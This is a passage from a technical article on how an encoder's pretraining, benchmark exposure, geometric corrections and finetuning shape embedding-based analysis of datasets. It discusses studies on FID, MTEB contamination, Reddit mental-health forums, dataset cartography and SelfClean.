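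The study is good evidence that extensive training on labels doesn't have to erase what the labels leave out. But the training differed from ordinary finetuning in several ways. It used hundreds of thousands of related labels instead of two or three, and it mixed in 26 million general images with captions to preserve what CLIP had already learned. It was also contrastive. In a smaller experiment with about 10 million images, Gu and colleagues instead used cross-entropy on separate class labels, the usual choice for finetuning, and the resulting encoder did worse on all the benchmarks they compared.

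Dataset size also mattered. On a test of recognising animals' attributes, the encoder trained on all 214 million images scored 69.5%, compared with 61.6% for the original CLIP. The encoder trained on 1 million images did worse than the original, and most datasets that analysts study are smaller than that.

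## What structure does a frozen encoder impose of its own?

Freezing an encoder keeps the labels of the dataset under study out of its weights, but the pretrained weights still determine which differences between items become large distances, which become small ones and which disappear. Some of the structure therefore comes from the encoder rather than the dataset, and analysts can often detect it by changing the encoder or how they measure.

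### The pretraining task

Pretraining preserves the differences that help with the pretraining task. A network that learns to name objects can treat two photographs of the same object alike, while one that learns to reconstruct images has to preserve differences in colour and texture. To isolate this effect, Pandolfo and colleagues trained the same small encoder design on the same images, once to classify them and once to reconstruct their pixels. The embeddings from classification formed a cluster for each class, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 formed two larger groups. In the embeddings from reconstruction, the clusters were weak or absent.

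Off-the-shelf encoders are harder to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) held the architecture fixed in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*. They embedded 37 photographs of emeralds with four frozen ViT-B/16 encoders, each with about 86 million weights. A gemologist had graded 21 of the stones as clean to the naked eye, 9 as moderately flawed and 7 as heavily flawed.

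The researchers trained each probe on 36 stones, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every stone. Each probe score below is an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random stone of a given grade above a random stone of another grade, averaged over the three grades. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Encoder | Pretraining task | Linear probe | Decision trees | Clean stones regraded after editing |
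|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Naming objects | 0.768 | 0.604 | 19.0% |
| SigLIP2 | Matching images to text | 0.735 | 0.706 | 38.1% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0% |
| DINOv3 | Matching the outputs of a copy of itself | 0.625 | 0.470 | 4.8% |
| Random vectors | – | 0.474 | 0.689 | – |

For the last column, the researchers used Photoshop to draw dark deposits inside the 21 clean stones and changed nothing else in the pictures. The linear probe gave 8 of the edited stones a worse grade with SigLIP2 but changed no grades with MAE, where the average change in its score was close to zero. An analyst who used only MAE might conclude that the flaws hardly distinguish the stones.

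Hackett and colleagues suggest that MAE's embeddings contain the grades in a form that decision trees can use but a linear probe can't. The evidence is weak because the same kind of decision trees scored 0.689 on random vectors, which contain no information about emeralds. Only MAE and the supervised ViT were trained on the same images, from ImageNet, so they give the cleanest comparison of training tasks. But with 37 stones, even the gap between 0.768 and 0.636 is uncertain.

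The editing test is also useful for data other than gemstones. An analyst who cares about a particular difference can introduce it into some items by hand and check whether their embeddings change. If they don't, the encoder can't provide evidence about that difference, and the analyst needs one pretrained on a different task.

### Labels used in pretraining

The best-documented case of pretraining labels distorting a measurement comes from image generation. Researchers rank image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images in the embedding space of Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. If the real embeddings have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

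$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID should mean that the generated images closely resemble the real ones.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined which parts of an image affect the FID. ImageNet has no category for people or faces. In portraits, the FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face that matched the object Inception had recognised, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several categories, the sensitive areas were more often on the cat. A single linear layer turns Inception's embeddings into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so training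 did little to make the embeddings represent anything that doesn't help tell those classes apart.

They then tried to lower the FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 images with one generator, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise the FID, and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. The generator never changed, and the selected images did not look clearly better. The distance fell by these amounts when they recomputed it with different encoders:

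| Images | Inception | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Places | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The large drop for Inception was expected because the weights were chosen to produce it. The drop for ResNet-50 is more informative because that network played no part in the selection but had also learned to classify ImageNet. The distances for SwAV, which learned without labels, and CLIP, which learned from captions, improved much less. CLIP is sensitive to some improvements, since its distance fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better.

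Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared such scores with human judgments. More than 1,000 participants judged whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators. Diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, fooled people most often on three of the four image collections, yet the FID often ranked an older type of generator above them. Stein and colleagues found that the difference was not explained by diffusion models producing less varied images.

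A newer classifier trained on more ImageNet categories also tended to respond to single objects, so better architecture and more labels didn't solve the problem. The rankings agreed much better with people's judgments when the researchers replaced Inception with DINOv2, which learned without labels. But DINOv3, a later encoder of the same family, did worst on the emeralds, so an encoder that suits one question can fail on another.

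The same distortion can affect the clustering of portraits. If the encoder is an ImageNet classifier, the clusters may follow neckties and hats and depend little on the faces. Repeating the analysis with an encoder that never learned those categories is a sensible check.

### Encoders that have already seen the labels

Sometimes an encoder's makers have trained it on the same labels that an analyst wants to study. Freezing its weights doesn't undo that training.

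*NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes a text encoder from Nvidia that twice reached first place on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large set of tests for such encoders. The first of its two training stages used mainly questions and passages that answer them. The second added labelled datasets from MTEB, including banking questions sorted into 77 kinds, tweets sorted by emotion and posts from 20 newsgroups.

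In the final version of the encoder, most of these labels entered through contrastive learning. For each text, the partner was another text with the same label, and the texts to push away had different labels. In the first version, the second stage changed the average MTEB scores as follows:

| Type of test | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (15 datasets) | 59.00 | 59.36 |
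| Clustering (11 datasets) | 45.44 | 52.80 |
| Classification (12 datasets) | 73.93 | 87.35 |

The gains were largest on the types of test whose labels were added to the training data. The second stage also introduced other data and changed the training procedure, so exposure to labels may not explain all of the improvement. In the final version, pairing texts with others from the same class, instead of with class names, raised the clustering score from 53.04 to 58.46.

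Lee and colleagues trained on the training splits and, for the clustering datasets, removed texts that matched the test set. This protects the benchmark against memorised test items, but an analysis that uses the encoder can still be circular. If someone embeds the banking questions with NV-Embed and finds 77 tidy clusters, the clusters may exist because Nvidia trained the encoder to form them. In the earlier formula, the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ already depend on the labels $Y$.

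*LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) lists many of the same training datasets as NV-Embed, including the banking questions, the emotion tweets and the newsgroup posts. It also omits the test splits.

The maintainers of MTEB publish a measure of exposure. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define a zero-shot score:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

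Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number whose training data the encoder has seen. E5-Mistral, for example, scores 95% on the English benchmark. The highest-ranking models on an older version of that benchmark had trained on its tasks. The maintainers at first hid every model known to have seen the benchmark's training data, but users objected that this punished developers who had been honest about their training data, so the leaderboard now displays the score instead.

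A score of 95% has limited use for someone studying a single dataset, because that dataset might be among the other 5%. The analyst needs the list of training datasets. Even a complete list of benchmark datasets wouldn't cover similar labels from other sources, and many developers don't disclose their data.

Tests that rewrite the benchmark texts may not reveal exposure either. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compared scores on original and altered English texts. On average, the scores of exposed models fell by 0.49 points less than those of other models. They should have fallen further if the exposed models had merely memorised wording. The smaller drop is what one would expect if these models had learned the categories themselves, which is the kind of exposure that matters for geometry.

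New or private data offer better protection. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) reported the launch of a benchmark that combines open and private datasets, although the maintainers have since temporarily removed the column for private results, according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page. An analyst can apply the same idea by using texts collected after the encoder's release, or by having people label the existing texts in a new way. If the developers also publish the encoder as it was before training on labelled data, comparing the two versions would show how much of the clustering that training created.

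### A shared direction and a few dominant ones

Anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions, can make unrelated items look alike. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and an individual part $x_i$ that has length 1 and is perpendicular to $c$. The cosine similarity of two items is then

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2 + x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + 1}$$

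If $c$ has length 10, two items with opposite individual parts have a similarity of 0.98, two with unrelated parts have 0.99, and two identical items have 1. The individual parts can therefore change the similarity by at most 0.02. An average near 0.99, like the one reported earlier for BERT, need not mean that the texts are similar.

Centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every item, removes $c$. The three similarities become −1, 0 and 1. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every point by the same vector, but it makes cosine similarity depend on the sample. Adding a thousand cooking reviews to a collection of sports reviews changes the average, and therefore the centred similarity between any two of the original reviews.

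A few directions with far more variance than the rest can dominate the distances between items even after centring. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated dimensions has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That dimension accounts for $900/(900 + 767)$, or 54%, of both the variance and the average squared distance between items. If it reflects something like text length, the clusters will too.

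Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Pandolfo and colleagues, who use it to compare encoders, factor the covariance matrix as $C = LL^{\top}$ and replace each embedding by

$$\tilde{x} = L^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

The whitened embeddings have an average of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions.

Whitening can remove a real finding along with the distortion. If an analyst whitens the four corner points of the review rectangle, the rectangle becomes a square, and topic no longer outweighs tone, whether the original difference came from the reviews or from the encoder. In real embeddings, whitening also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise.

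Complete whitening does more harm to small datasets. When there are no more items than dimensions, it normally places all pairs of items at the same distance. The items then form a simplex, as class means do under neural collapse, and every cluster disappears. An analyst with 500 texts and 768 dimensions should remove only a few dominant directions, or whiten with a covariance estimated from a much larger collection.

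It takes little computation to measure cosine similarity before and after centring, and Euclidean distance before and after removing the leading directions. If two categories are close in only one of these measurements, their closeness depends on the correction, and the claim that they are close needs other evidence.

### Layer, pooling and prompt

The best layer depends on how the encoder was trained. Mohr and colleagues measured how well each of layers 5 to 12 of a frozen sentence encoder matched phrases to their paraphrases. The last layer did far better than the early ones, and anisotropy fell sharply near the end. The last layer was also dominant in the other sentence encoders they tested. Earlier studies of plain pretrained models, by contrast, found useful information spread across layers. Averaging several layers may therefore help with plain BERT but weaken a sentence encoder's embeddings.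 When Mohr and colleagues averaged the last four layers of their sentence encoder, its anisotropy more than doubled.

Pooling can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues trained versions of NV-Embed with different pooling methods. When each token could use only the tokens before it, the clustering score after the first training stage was 40.83 with the final marker's vector and 45.42 with the average of all token vectors. When tokens could use those on both sides, the gap shrank to 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the final marker's vector depends too much on the end of the text. Because each version was trained with its own pooling method, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a user switches methods after training. The safest starting point is the method used in training.

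Many current text encoders are also designed to take a prompt, a short text placed before the input. Chung and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of one family of encoders until they added support for its prompts. A prompt can also reintroduce information about the labels. For example, the LGAI report's instruction for emotion tweets is to classify the emotion into one of six categories. An analyst who uses such a prompt is asking for an arrangement by emotion, even though the weights stay frozen. For exploratory work, a neutral prompt is better, and the analyst should use the same one for every labeling.

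### Easy features take up more space

An encoder can represent two properties equally accurately while one accounts for far more of the variance in the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several properties of the same inputs. Properties that were simpler to compute or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variance, even when the network had learned all of them equally well.

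This could also explain the review rectangle. A single word such as "racket" or "saucepan" reveals the topic, but tone may depend on negation or sarcasm. An encoder might therefore put the topics further apart than the tones merely because topic is easier to compute. The same could be true of the film reviews in Moghadasi's study, where tone explained so little of the variance.

The bias affects every method that adds up squared differences, including k-means, principal components and RSA on raw distances. Linear probes are less affected, so an analyst can report a property's probe accuracy next to its share of the variance. If both are low, the encoder may not represent the property at all.

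A stronger test uses items whose differences are known. An analyst could write pairs of reviews that differ only in topic and pairs that differ only in tone, then have people rate how large each change is. If people rate the changes as equal but the encoder places the topic pairs four times as far apart as the tone pairs, that ratio comes from the encoder.

### What changes across vision models

SEMASIA lets researchers estimate how much pretraining choices matter across many encoders. Pandolfo and colleagues paired models that differed in one respect and compared their embeddings of four image collections. ImageNet has one version with 1,000 categories and another with about 21,000. Effective rank, as before, estimates how many directions the embeddings use. Isotropy here means the smallest coordinate variance divided by the largest.

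| Change | Spread | Effective rank | Isotropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger instead of smaller ImageNet | Up | Up | Up | Down |
| Finetuning from the larger to the smaller version | Down | Down | Down | No clear change |
| Adding altered copies of the training images | Up | No increase | Up | Up |
| Larger model of the same family | Up | Up | Down | Up |

The second row applies to many encoders that users would call frozen. Their makers pretrained them on a large collection and then finetuned them on the smaller ImageNet, which compressed the space before any analyst downloaded them. These models still had wider spaces and a higher effective rank than models trained only on the smaller ImageNet, so some effect of the broader pretraining remained after finetuning.

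The size of the space is therefore a poor basis for comparing datasets across encoders. If one dataset has an effective rank of 80 in a small model and another has 120 in a large one, the difference may come entirely from the models. Part of the effect of model size arises because larger models usually have more dimensions to fill. The statistical tests probably overstate certainty, since the same model can appear in several pairs and on all four image collections.

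Architecture also affected which items were neighbours. Pandolfo and colleagues connected each CIFAR-10 image to its ten nearest neighbours and measured properties of the resulting graph, such as how strongly its regions were connected. These properties helped predict the type of architecture even after allowing for the number of weights and the number of dimensions, although those two numbers were much better predictors.

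Neighbourhoods were nonetheless more stable across models than the directions of greatest variance. For each of five pairs of models, the researchers compared the two models' first 20 principal components, then 20 patterns derived from their neighbour graphs. The graph patterns often matched when the principal components looked unrelated. An analyst who interprets the first principal component as "the main theme of the dataset" is therefore relying on one of the less reproducible parts of the geometry.

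Coarse groups were more stable than fine ones. Pandolfo and colleagues clustered images in two models that differed only in the version of ImageNet used for pretraining. They measured the overlap of cluster $A$ in one model with cluster $B$ in the other as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two clusters hold 100 images each and share 80, $J$ is $80/120$, or 0.67. With three clusters per model, most clusters had one clear counterpart in the other model. With ten, a cluster in one model often corresponded to several in the other. On a mixture of three collections, both models broadly separated clothing, handwritten digits and natural photographs. These comparisons cover only a few models, and the detailed maps of concepts in SEMASIA come from a single one. This is not enough evidence to support the claim that such clusters are consistent across all models.

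Text encoders also differ in which texts they place near each other. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) took pairs of texts, such as a sentence and its translation, and measured how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two shared in each of 25 encoders. Encoders with more overlap scored better on the corresponding MTEB test, with a rank correlation of up to 0.97 for translations, but overlap had little relation to scores for contradictory sentences. The translation result partly follows from the method, because an encoder that puts a sentence next to its translation will give both similar neighbours and also pass the test. Still, it shows that good and bad encoders can arrange the same texts quite differently, so we can't assume that any two encoders agree.

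### What agreement between encoders can show

Finding the same clusters with several encoders does not prove that the clusters belong to the data, though a well-known theory supports that conclusion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence is that the similarities between items match more closely across larger and better models, even when one model processes images and the other text.

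The highest score between vision and language models in that paper was about 0.16, on a neighbour-overlap scale that runs to 1. The paper leaves open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise. Pandolfo and colleagues stress that convergence is imperfect, because even models with the same design can end up with incompatible spaces.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even when the representations have nothing in common. The effect is easy to calculate for linear CKA. If two encoders give $n$ items independent random vectors of $d$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly

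$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n}$$

Two meaningless representations with 768 dimensions get a similarity score of about 0.88 when compared on 100 items, but about 0.07 on 10,000 items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled items. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This is consistent with SEMASIA, where neighbour graphs were more stable.

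Agreement that survives this correction can still come from shared training. Suppose the distances in each encoder are the sum of three independent parts: the true structure of the data with variance 4, a bias from common training data with variance 4, and an error specific to the encoder with variance 2. Any two encoders then have a correlation of

$$\frac{4 + 4}{4 + 4 + 2} = 0.8$$

but the correlation of each with the true structure is only $\sqrt{4/10}$, or 0.63. Averaging many encoders removes the individual errors and raises this to at most $\sqrt{4/8}$, or 0.71. More encoders of the same kind can't remove the bias they share.

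In the FID experiment, the selected images appeared greatly improved when measured with either Inception or ResNet-50. Because these encoders have different architectures, an analyst who used only these two might have taken their agreement as confirmation, but both had been trained on the same ImageNet labels.

Agreement between encoders is stronger evidence for a cluster when the encoders were trained differently. A cluster that appears with an ImageNet classifier, an encoder trained on captions and one trained without labels has better support than a cluster that appears with three ImageNet classifiers. Even encoders trained in such different ways may have learned from overlapping collections of web images, with the same gaps in what people photograph and upload. For text encoders, overlap is harder to rule out because many developers keep their training data secret.

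Analysts can avoid this dependence by using evidence from outside the encoders. Stein and colleagues could choose between Inception and DINOv2 because they had asked people about the same images. Expert ratings, laboratory measurements or later outcomes can serve the same purpose for other datasets. Disagreement between encoders is also useful. If reviews divide by tone in one encoder and by topic in the other three, the analyst knows which claim to check by reading the reviews.

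## When does finetuning help to study a dataset, and what checks does it need?

Expert judgments can test both finetuned and frozen encoders. The strongest counterexample to the advice to freeze comes from the June 2026 study in which Zhu and colleagues embedded Reddit posts with two Qwen3 encoders, one with 0.6 billion weights (0.6B) and one with 4 billion (4B). In one comparison, the finetuned encoder matched the experts better than the frozen one did.

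### Forum names and shared symptoms

The posts came from 28 forums, 17 related to mental health and 11 controls on subjects such as jokes, fitness and legal advice. As a reference, Zhu and colleagues drew up a table of 14 symptoms, including sleep disturbance and excessive worry. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology, independently marked which symptoms characterise each forum, without seeing any embedding results. They agreed on 94% of the entries, and a third person settled the rest.

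The expert distance between two forums with symptom lists $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard distance:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The depression forum has nine symptoms and the bipolar forum has eight of them, so the distance between the two forums is $1 - 8/9$, or 0.11. Depression and anxiety share four symptoms out of ten, so their distance is 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues finetuned each encoder to predict which of the 28 forums a post came from, then used RSA to compare the distances between the forums' class means with the expert distances. Over the 17 mental-health forums, finetuning raised agreement from 0.541 to 0.712 with the 0.6B encoder and from 0.628 to 0.763 with the 4B encoder, so finetuning the small encoder helped more than switching to the large one without finetuning.

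The forum names, like the emotion names in the earlier example, don't specify which categories are alike, so the improvement is not circular. The information must have come from the posts or from pretraining, and finetuning made it more prominent. To estimate roughly how much, suppose each distance is the sum of a part that follows the symptoms and an unrelated part, such as differences in jargon. A correlation of 0.541 then means the unrelated part has 2.4 times the variance of the symptom part. At 0.712, the two variances are about equal.

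### The full set of forums and the controls

The results for all 28 forums look better but are less informative:

| Agreement with the expert table | 0.6B frozen | 0.6B finetuned | 4B frozen | 4B finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mental-health forums | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All 28 forums | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| Controlling for mental health versus control | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |
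| Controlling for emotional tone | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Controlling for writing style | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Controlling for emotional and social vocabulary | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Controlling for topic | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Zhu and colleagues gave the control forums no symptoms. Of the 378 pairs of forums, 242 include at least one control forum, and the expert distances for those pairs follow from this decision rather than from judgments about symptoms. The expert table therefore has a correlation of 0.71 with a "domain" table that records only whether a pair mixes a mental-health forum with a control forum. An encoder can score well on the full set just by distinguishing depression from legal advice, which a frozen encoder already does.

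The controls use partial correlation. If $M$ is the table of distances from the model, $E$ the expert table and $C$ the table for the competing explanation, the agreement that remains is

$$\rho_{ME \cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{ME} - \rho_{MC}\,\rho_{EC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MC}^2)(1-\rho_{EC}^2)}}$$

Emotional tone explains little of the agreement, and topic explains the most. Finetuning still adds 0.04 to 0.05 after the control for topic, about the same as without the control. This control may also be too strict. In a forum where people discuss insomnia, sleep is both a topic and a symptom, so removing topic also removes some of the symptom structure.

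The last four controls appear to use all 28 forums, because the scores after controlling for tone are well above 0.541. Zhu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that tone and style don't explain the full-set agreement, but they haven't shown this for the larger gain among the 17 mental-health forums.

### How far the result extends

The gain of 0.171 is large but has considerable uncertainty. The 95% interval for the 0.6B encoder is 0.404 to 0.658 when it is frozen and 0.617 to 0.791 after finetuning. Zhu and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling posts, so the intervals do not cover variation between finetuning runs or the choice of forums. Both encoders also belong to one model family, and all the posts come from one collection.

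The forum names were also unusually suitable labels, because an encoder has to use what people say about their condition to tell the depression forum from the anxiety forum, and much of what they say is about symptoms. Finetuning on the year of each post would probably not have produced the same gain. The expert table is not entirely independent of the forums, because the annotators could mark a symptom if the forum's description or rules mentioned it.

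Finetuning stopped well before the stage at which theory predicts equal distances between all class means. Classification accuracy levelled off at about 0.83 for the smaller encoder and 0.87 for the larger one, so the smaller encoder still assigns about one post in six to the wrong forum. These errors are probably most common between forums with similar posts, which helps keep those forums' class means close together. Zhu and colleagues similarly claim that finetuning leaves ambiguity mainly between forums with similar symptoms, but their scores for this come from a simulation with six artificial categories. Longer training could push the class means towards equal distances and undo the gain.

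The class means probably included posts used for finetuning, because Zhu and colleagues define the training loss and the class means over the same set of documents and report no held-out split. This may not have inflated the agreement, since memorising where each post came from would not teach an encoder which forums share symptoms. But the distances could differ for new posts. In Zhou and Srikumar's experiments, finetuning made the label distances in the training and test sets diverge, sometimes by a lot.

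The result shows that finetuning can bring out real structure that the labels do not specify, but not that it usually does. For example, training the text encoder mE5 on emotion labels reduced its agreement with the psychologists' circle of emotions.

### Questions that require training on the labels

Some questions about a dataset are about its labels, such as how hard a label is to learn from the text, or which items seem mislabelled based on the predictions of a model that has learned the task. Finetuning on the labels is not a circularity problem for these questions, because the labels are part of what is being studied.

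Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, answer such questions by recording how a model's predictions change during finetuning. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they note the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to an item's correct label. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \mu)^2}$$

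Here are three invented reviews and their probabilities over four passes:

| Review | Probability of the given label | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent saucepan" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| "Broke in a week", labelled as praise | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |
| "Well, it certainly is a racket" | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |

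Plotting the two numbers for every item gives a data map. It shows how a particular model learned each item but, unlike an embedding map, does not show which items resemble each other.

The training history can reveal labelling errors that the final embeddings don't show. Before the model memorises a review's wrong label, training on correctly labelled reviews moves its prediction for that review towards the correct label. This lowers the average probability the model gives the wrong label over the course of training.

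Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the idea by reversing 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two possible answers. When they retrained RoBERTa-large, its confidence fell on the reversed items. They then trained a simple classifier to spot label errors from confidence alone and applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

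Among SNLI pairs labeled by several annotators, the model's confidence also tended to be lower where the annotators agreed less, even though the model had been trained only on majority labels. A data map might therefore recover some of the disagreement that was hard to see in the finetuned embeddings of offensive tweets.

A map depends on the model used to make it. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar architectures produced similar-looking maps, but an individual item could fall in a different region. Between runs with different random starting values, confidence and variability on WinoGrande had average correlations of at least 0.75. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) compared four encoders on film reviews and found that most items kept roughly the same position. Reviews written by a language model were more likely than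 human ones to be easy for one encoder and hard for another.

### Usable information

Data maps score the items that the model trains on, so enough passes through the data can make almost everything look easy. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure difficulty on held-out items instead. Their example is encryption. If someone encrypts a set of reviews, the text still contains all the information about tone, but a model such as BERT can't use it. They therefore define information relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$:

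$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a model in the family can reach when it sees the input. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without the input. To estimate them, a researcher finetunes one copy of the model normally ($g'$) and another on empty texts ($g$), which learns only how common each label is. The score for a single held-out item is its pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, or PVI:

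$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

If praise and complaints are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a review's correct tone, the review's PVI is 0.85 bits. If it assigns 0.1, the PVI is −2.32 bits, which is negative because reading the review lowered the probability of the correct tone from 0.5 to 0.1. The average PVI over all held-out items gives the usable information in the dataset.

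This method can uncover facts about a dataset that distances between embeddings would not show. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, BERT could use an average of 1.19 bits of information. It could still use 1.13 bits with the words in random order, so word order hardly mattered. With the first sentence missing, it could use 0.57 bits, even though judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both. The people who wrote the second sentences had evidently left clues in their wording. In a collection of hateful and offensive posts, 50 words accounted for about two-thirds of the usable information.

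PVI scores depend on the model, and how closely models agree depends on the dataset. On SNLI, four models' scores correlated above 0.80 with one another. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to CoLA having less usable information, which makes the estimates noisier. Overfitting also affects the scores before it affects accuracy. After ten passes through SNLI, usable information on the test set was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

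Usable information also allows a direct comparison between freezing and finetuning. Finetuning could produce the same model as a linear probe on a frozen encoder by leaving the encoder weights unchanged. With unlimited data, usable information is therefore at least as high for finetuned models as for the probe. The difference, measured in bits on the same held-out items, shows how much finetuning adds to prediction. If it is close to zero, the frozen embeddings already contained nearly everything the task needs in a form that a linear probe can use.

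Difficulty scores are less reliable for choosing training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande and got 87.6% accuracy on a separate test, compared with 86.0% when they used the full dataset. But in Lago and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, models trained on subsets of hard items generally did worse than those trained on other selections. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), which extends PVI to finetuning large language models, argues that covering the range of a dataset matters more than difficulty.

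### Adapting to a dataset without its labels

A frozen encoder may fit unusual data poorly, such as microscope images or particle collisions. An analyst can then train the encoder on the dataset's items without its labels. In the notation used earlier, the weights become $\theta(\theta_0, X)$, so the embeddings depend on the inputs $X$ but not on the labels $Y$. This adapts the encoder to the data while avoiding circularity.

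SelfClean, the method that Gröger and colleagues developed for finding problems in image collections, goes further and discards the pretrained weights. It trains a small encoder from random weights on the collection itself, errors included. The training method, DINO, teaches the network to give similar outputs for different croppings and recolourings of the same picture. Gröger and colleagues added off-topic images, near-duplicates and wrong labels to STL-10, a set of 5,000 photographs, and compared three encoders. The scores are average precision, in per cent, which is high when the real problems come near the top of the ranked list:

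| Encoder's training | Off-topic images | Near-duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 1.6 | 24.6 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet, without labels (DINO) | 13.7 | 6.1 | 69.5 |
| STL-10 itself, without labels (DINO) | 27.4 | 47.1 | 24.8 |

Training on the collection itself worked best for two of the three problems, even though ImageNet has more than a million images. For label errors, the ImageNet encoders were much better. A likely reason is that recognising a wrong label requires knowing what the categories look like, and 5,000 photographs are too few to learn this well. STL-10's photographs also came from ImageNet, so the pretrained encoders had trained on similar images. ImageNet's labels can't be the main reason, since the encoder trained without them did best.

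Choices made in label-free training affect the geometry of the embeddings. When Gröger and colleagues stopped altering the colour and size of the training images, the score for near-duplicates rose from 47.1 to 67.2, but the score for off-topic images fell from 27.4 to 4.2. Each alteration trains the encoder to ignore a kind of difference, so recolouring pictures of skin during training could make it ignore the redness that distinguishes two diseases.

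*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) put the method to a harder test, using real errors. Medical crowd workers checked a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. Encoders trained without labels were very good at finding near-duplicates. SelfClean found label errors better than its rivals did, but it ranked a wrongly labelled photograph above a correctly labelled one only 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

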